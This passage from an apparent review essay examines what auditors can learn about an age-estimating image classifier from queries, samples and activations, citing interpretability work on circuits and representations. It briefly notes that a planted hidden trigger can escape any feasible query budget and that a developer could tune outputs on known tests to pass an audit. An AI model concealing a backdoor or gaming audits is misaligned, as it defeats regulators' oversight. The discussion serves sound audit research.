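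| Rule | Correct predictions on new images, including some on which rival rules disagree | GIFT and SAIA to propose the rule; edits of several concepts at once to test it | Rivals that nobody thought of |
| Mechanism | Activations that vary with glasses, and changes to them that alter the output as predicted on new images | TCAV, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders to propose the variable; ablation and steering to test it | Other internal explanations that fit as well |

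Labels or scores are enough to test the first three claims, but the mechanism claim requires activations.

### Why queries can't fix the whole function

Many thousands of queries still leave most of the decision rule untested. The argument that they can't determine it has four premises:

1. The decision rule assigns an output to every possible image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.
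2. An auditor can submit only a tiny fraction of these images.
3. For any set of submitted images, there is another function that gives the same outputs on all of them and a different output on some other image.
4. Nothing else the auditor knows rules out that other function.

The auditor therefore can't determine from the outputs which function the classifier computes. The first two premises are hard to dispute for images of ordinary size. The third holds logically because we can copy the classifier's function and change its output for one image that nobody submitted.

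The fourth premise is the one to question. Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions", and the right assumption can make a great difference. Suppose the auditor knows that a score depends on two numbers in a linear way:

```
score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b
```

Three queries, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then determine w₁, w₂ and b, which give the score for every other input.

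Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this idea to networks with several layers. Their networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is linear within each of many regions of the input space, and its slope changes where a hidden unit switches on or off. Their algorithm finds these changes by querying points along a line. The boundary where a first-layer unit switches is flat, and the algorithm works out the unit's weights from the boundary's position. Boundaries for later units bend where they cross those of earlier units, and the algorithm uses the angle of the bend to work out the weight between the two units.

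Rolnick and Körding proved that, under certain conditions, their method recovers the whole network except for the order of the units and the scale of their weights. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

This is an exception to the finite-query argument, but it would be hard to use in an audit of an age classifier. The method covers fully connected networks, whereas many image classifiers are convolutional. It also needs precise scores and input values far outside the range of any photograph. Even if it recovered all the weights, which determine the output for every image, the auditor would still have to run the network on faces with and without glasses to learn how often glasses change the output.

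### What a sample can show

An auditor who can't determine the whole function can still estimate how it behaves on a population of images. Suppose that adding glasses changes the label for a share p of the faces in some population. The probability of seeing no change in n randomly chosen faces is

```
(1 − p)ⁿ        for p = 0.01 and n = 300:   0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049
```

If the rate were 1% or higher, 300 faces in a row would show no change less than 5% of the time. An auditor who sees this result can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n faces without a change, the limit is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 such faces would put it at about 0.1%.

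The calculation assumes the auditor drew the faces independently from the population the claim is about. Ten photographs each of 30 people don't count as 300 independent faces. It also assumes the edits worked. If the editor returned 60 of the 300 faces unchanged, only 240 remain, and the limit rises to 1.2%. Even then, the limit applies only to the kinds of face the editor can edit.

A low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 5% of the population has grey hair, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 grey-haired faces. Seeing no change in those 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18% in that group. An auditor concerned about the group should sample it separately.

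Testing many concepts also requires more images per concept. With 300 faces for each of 50 concepts, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 50 could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 50 limits of 1% hold, the auditor would need about 690 faces per concept.

Measuring an effect precisely takes more images than showing that it is rare. If glasses change 10% of labels, all in the same direction, the auditor needs about 3,500 faces for a margin of error of one percentage point.

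The same calculation works for rules. If a rule correctly predicts the labels of 300 new images, its error rate on such images is probably below 1%. But a rival rule may do just as well. For example, the rules "wears glasses" and "wears glasses or a hat" differ only on people who wear a hat without glasses. If 0.5% of the people in the photographs do, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none, and both rules would then make the same predictions. Drawing more photographs at random is an inefficient way to decide between the rules. An auditor who has thought of hats can instead add one to a few dozen faces without glasses and check whether the labels change.

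None of these limits applies to images chosen to fool the classifier. A teenager who wants to pass an age check can try on ten pairs of glasses and use the pair that works. If someone has planted a hidden trigger, so that the classifier responds to one rare pattern, any feasible number of queries can miss it.

### The same outputs from different mechanisms

Even if an auditor knew the output for every possible image, the mechanism could remain unknown. Consider two toy networks whose inputs are g, which is 1 for a face with glasses and 0 otherwise, and h, which does the same for grey hair:

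```
Network A:   a₁ = ReLU(g)    a₂ = ReLU(h)    score = a₁ + a₂
Network B:   b  = ReLU(g + h)                score = b
```

Both networks give a face a score of 0 if it has neither glasses nor grey hair, 1 if it has one of them and 2 if it has both. Network A has a hidden unit for glasses, and setting a₁ to zero removes the effect of glasses without affecting grey hair. Network B has no such unit. When b equals 1, the face could have either glasses or grey hair. Comparing the networks' scores cannot reveal that A uses a hidden unit for glasses and B does not, because both give the same score to every face.

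An input that no photograph would produce can distinguish the two networks. If g is 1 and h is −0.5, network A gives 1 and network B gives 0.5. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm relies on being able to submit such inputs, which is partly why it can recover so much about the inside of a network.

Two networks can differ internally yet give the same output for every input. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogued ways to change the weights of a network with one hidden layer without changing its function. They proved that these changes all affect the hidden activations through three basic operations: adding, duplicating and rescaling units. For example, we can add a hidden unit that responds strongly to glasses but has an outgoing weight of zero. The score stays the same for every input,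 but the layer now contains information about glasses that the network doesn't use. Rolnick and Körding's method can't find this unit, because the unit never changes the slope of the output.

Theiss and colleagues measured the similarity between hidden activations for every pair of inputs, a common way to compare networks. The resulting patterns of similarity could be nearly uncorrelated for two networks with exactly the same function and highly correlated for networks with different functions. An auditor therefore can't infer from similar activations that two classifiers follow the same rule.

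Theiss and colleagues also found conditions under which the pattern is unique. If we select by minimum norm, which favours small weights, from all the networks that compute a given function, each feature's weight in the pattern reflects its contribution to the output. Training methods that penalise large weights push networks towards this minimum, but an auditor can't assume that they reached it.

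Good performance on new images isn't enough to identify the decision rule either. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) found that neither generalisation error nor robustness to noisy inputs determines how a two-layer linear network represents its task. Robustness to noise in the weights did narrow the possible representations.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that output the same picture of a skull but are organised very differently inside. People evolved one step by step by choosing pictures they liked on the website Picbreeder, and ordinary training produced the other. These networks compute a colour for each position in the picture, so the researchers could display each hidden unit as an image. The evolved network was far better organised. The researchers describe single concepts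 in the trained network as split into disconnected pieces and mixed up with unrelated concepts.

They suspect that large trained networks often have this problem, but a network that draws one picture is weak evidence about an age classifier. If they are right, a classifier could have several partial variables for glasses, each active on different faces. Removing only one variable would then understate how much the classifier depends on glasses.

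### Several internal explanations for one network

Activations can tell an auditor that network A has a unit for glasses and network B doesn't. In larger networks, though, several internal explanations may fit equally well. Take the rule "old if the face has exactly one of glasses and grey hair". Here are two ways to compute it:

```
(glasses or grey hair)  and not  (glasses and grey hair)
(glasses and not grey hair)  or  (grey hair and not glasses)
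```

The intermediate steps differ but give the same results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute this function, called XOR, on two abstract inputs. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every part of it.

The first step was to look for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right outputs when everything else is removed. This search found 85 circuits. On average, each had more than 500 consistent interpretations of its units as logical operations, for a total of over 45,000 explanations.

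They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their intermediate steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced some of its activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

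Across many small networks, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because each part then had more to compute.

XOR has only four input combinations, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Photographs vary far more and should rule out more explanations, but an image classifier also has far more parts that could match an explanation. Méloux and colleagues used somewhat more realistic data, studying a network that separates handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone.

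One response is that many of these explanations may describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare words and word fragments. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The tests also detected the difference in small networks known to use different components for two rules. This is good evidence that different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. It doesn't address the harder part of Méloux and colleagues' result, that two different algorithms both matched one network.

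Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 hidden units in language models. For questions such as which company founder or film character fits a two-step description, changing the group's activations made the model prefer another answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the group contained two smaller sets with no unit in common, and changing either set was enough to change the preferred answer. An auditor who found one such set for glasses could say that changing it alters the output, but not that it is the only variable for glasses.

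Another of Yavuz's experiments shows a weakness in the common control of comparing selected units with random ones. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected units to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The 27% drop therefore doesn't show that these units store facts about capitals. For the same reason, an auditor should also replace a supposed glasses variable with its value from other photographs, both with and without glasses. The output should change only when the replacement changes whether glasses are present.

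Everything so far assumes a fairly simple correspondence between activations and concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation from activations to an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a grammatical task. These models were untrained, so the match came from the translation rather than from anything they had learned.

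Most methods avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as directions in activation space. This assumes that classifiers store concepts linearly, which may be wrong for some of them. Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but argue that an explanation should also predict what a system will do in new cases, which a contrived translation is unlikely to do. An auditor who finds a direction for glasses in one set of photographs can therefore test it by using it to predict how the output will change for sunglasses, older faces or pictures from another camera.

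Linear methods can still be ambiguous. CRAFT, which splits activations into concepts and the amount of each, can have more than one exact solution. Suppose two crops from photographs have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2):

```
Solution 1:   directions (1, 0) and (0, 1)     amounts: crop 1 = (2, 1),  crop 2 = (1, 2)
Solution 2:   directions (2, 1) and (1, 2)     amounts: crop 1 = (1, 0),  crop 2 = (0, 1)
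```

Both solutions reproduce the activations exactly without negative numbers. Each crop mixes two concepts in the first solution and shows a single concept in the second. Adding crops with activations near (1, 0) and (0, 1) would rule out the second solution, so a varied set of images helps. Running the method several times from different starting points would show whether it finds the same concepts each time.

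Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. That seems reasonable for an engineer who wants to reduce a classifier's dependence on glasses, but less satisfactory when a company gives a regulator one explanation as the reason for its classifier's decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines this situation by varying seven choices in the analysis, and concludes that evidence from circuits does not hold under changes that a competent analyst could defend. A regulator could reasonably ask for the results under several such choices instead of the one the company preferred.

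### One response, several names

Suppose the auditor has shown that adding ordinary dark-framed glasses raises the score for "old". "Glasses" is the obvious name for what the classifier responds to, but "dark rims around the eyes" and "something in front of the eyes" fit the same result. More pictures of dark-framed glasses won't help, because all three descriptions apply to every one of them. The auditor needs pictures to which only some of the descriptions apply:

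| Added to the face | Glasses | Dark rims around the eyes | Something in front of the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-framed glasses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rimless glasses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frames drawn in face paint | No | Yes | No |
| A clear face shield | No | No | Yes |

If only the two kinds of glasses raise the score, "glasses" is the best of the three names. The auditor cannot test every possible name, so it helps to publish the test images with the conclusion. If someone later suggests "reflections from a lens", readers can check whether the images already rule it out.

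The results may not fit any named concept exactly. If both kinds of glasses raise the score, and so does face paint on a few faces, we could say that the classifier detects glasses, with errors on those few faces. We could also define a more complicated concept that includes those faces, and say that the classifier detects it without error. Geiger and colleagues discuss the same choice for internal variables. The complicated description fits the known cases better, but they suggest that the simpler one may be more useful for predicting new cases. This is a good reason to prefer "glasses", provided that the auditor also reports the exceptions.

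### Rules with no short statement

A classifier's rule may be too complicated to state briefly, even if every concept in it has a name. Twenty concepts that can each be present or absent form about a million combinations. A rule assigns "old" or "young" to each combination, so the number of possible rules has more than 315,000 digits. The number of 100-word texts with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has only 401 digits, so almost none of the possible rules can be stated in 100 words from that vocabulary.

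However, training doesn't pick a rule at random. Geiger and colleagues cite research suggesting that both people and neural networks tend to learn in ways that favour compact solutions. The counting argument shows that a short statement of the rule may not exist, but it doesn't show that one is unlikely for a particular classifier.

A classifier may also use no concepts that people would recognise. Spanos and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that a classifier understands images in human terms, though their results with V-CECE don't show how often that assumption is wrong. A classifier might instead add up thousands of faint differences in skin texture, none of which has a name or changes the label by itself.

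An auditor can measure how often a short rule fails to predict the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of faces "young", so that always guessing "young" would be wrong for 40% of them. If the rule "old if the face has glasses or grey hair" is wrong for only 10% of new faces, it removes three quarters of those errors. The classifier may label the remaining 10% by a rule that nobody has found, or by one that nobody could state. The auditor can still publish those faces so that others can look for a pattern.

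### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Besides the number of possible inputs and the influence of the auditor's choices, they give several reasons:

- An auditor who sees only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately, for instance to tell whether a filter or the model itself blocked a response.
- A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have a bias in its internal reasoning. A developer who knows the tests could also adjust the outputs for those cases and leave the underlying fault in place.
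- Explanations based on changing inputs often fail to identify what caused an output.
- Finding a fault from outside gives developers little guidance on how to fix it.

White-box access also allows more powerful, gradient-guided searches for failures. This makes it much easier to show that some input causes an image classifier to fail, though that input may only be an adversarial example.

Their most interesting argument is that activations can provide evidence that something is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. An auditor with access to activations can check whether a probe can tell conservative users from liberal ones, and if the activations don't contain that information, the chatbot can't be using it.

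The same reasoning would apply to glasses. If a layer contained no trace of them, and all information had to pass through it, glasses could not affect the output. But it is hard to show that there is no trace. A linear probe can miss information that the classifier stores in another form, and a more powerful probe can fail because it had too few examples. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem. Later results by Méloux, Sutter and their colleagues add to the difficulty by showing that an internal explanation can pass a strict test without ruling out competing explanations.

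Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit. They argue that it suits AI systems well because auditors can easily query them repeatedly, and that the results faithfully show how the systems would behave in practice. An auditor can also use the same procedure whatever is inside the system. Cen and Alur leave open when an audit needs more access, so their position is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say.

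Both sides are partly right about image classifiers because they have different claims in mind. A regulator can measure how often glasses change the result of an age check by using a large sample of well-edited photographs, without seeing the classifier's internals. Activations might help the regulator choose which concepts to test, but they wouldn't make the measured rate more accurate. However, black-box access is a poor way to find out whether the developer has removed the classifier's internal dependence on glasses or only corrected its outputs for known test images.

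An edit that changes only the glasses can identify a cause of the classifier's decision. Casper and colleagues' objection to explanations based on changed inputs is therefore too broad for this setting, though it applies to audits without controls.

They also recommend what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For instance, Lang and colleagues' panel needed help from researchers who knew the screening programme to explain the effect of corneal arcus. The classifier's outputs and activations would not have contained what those researchers knew.
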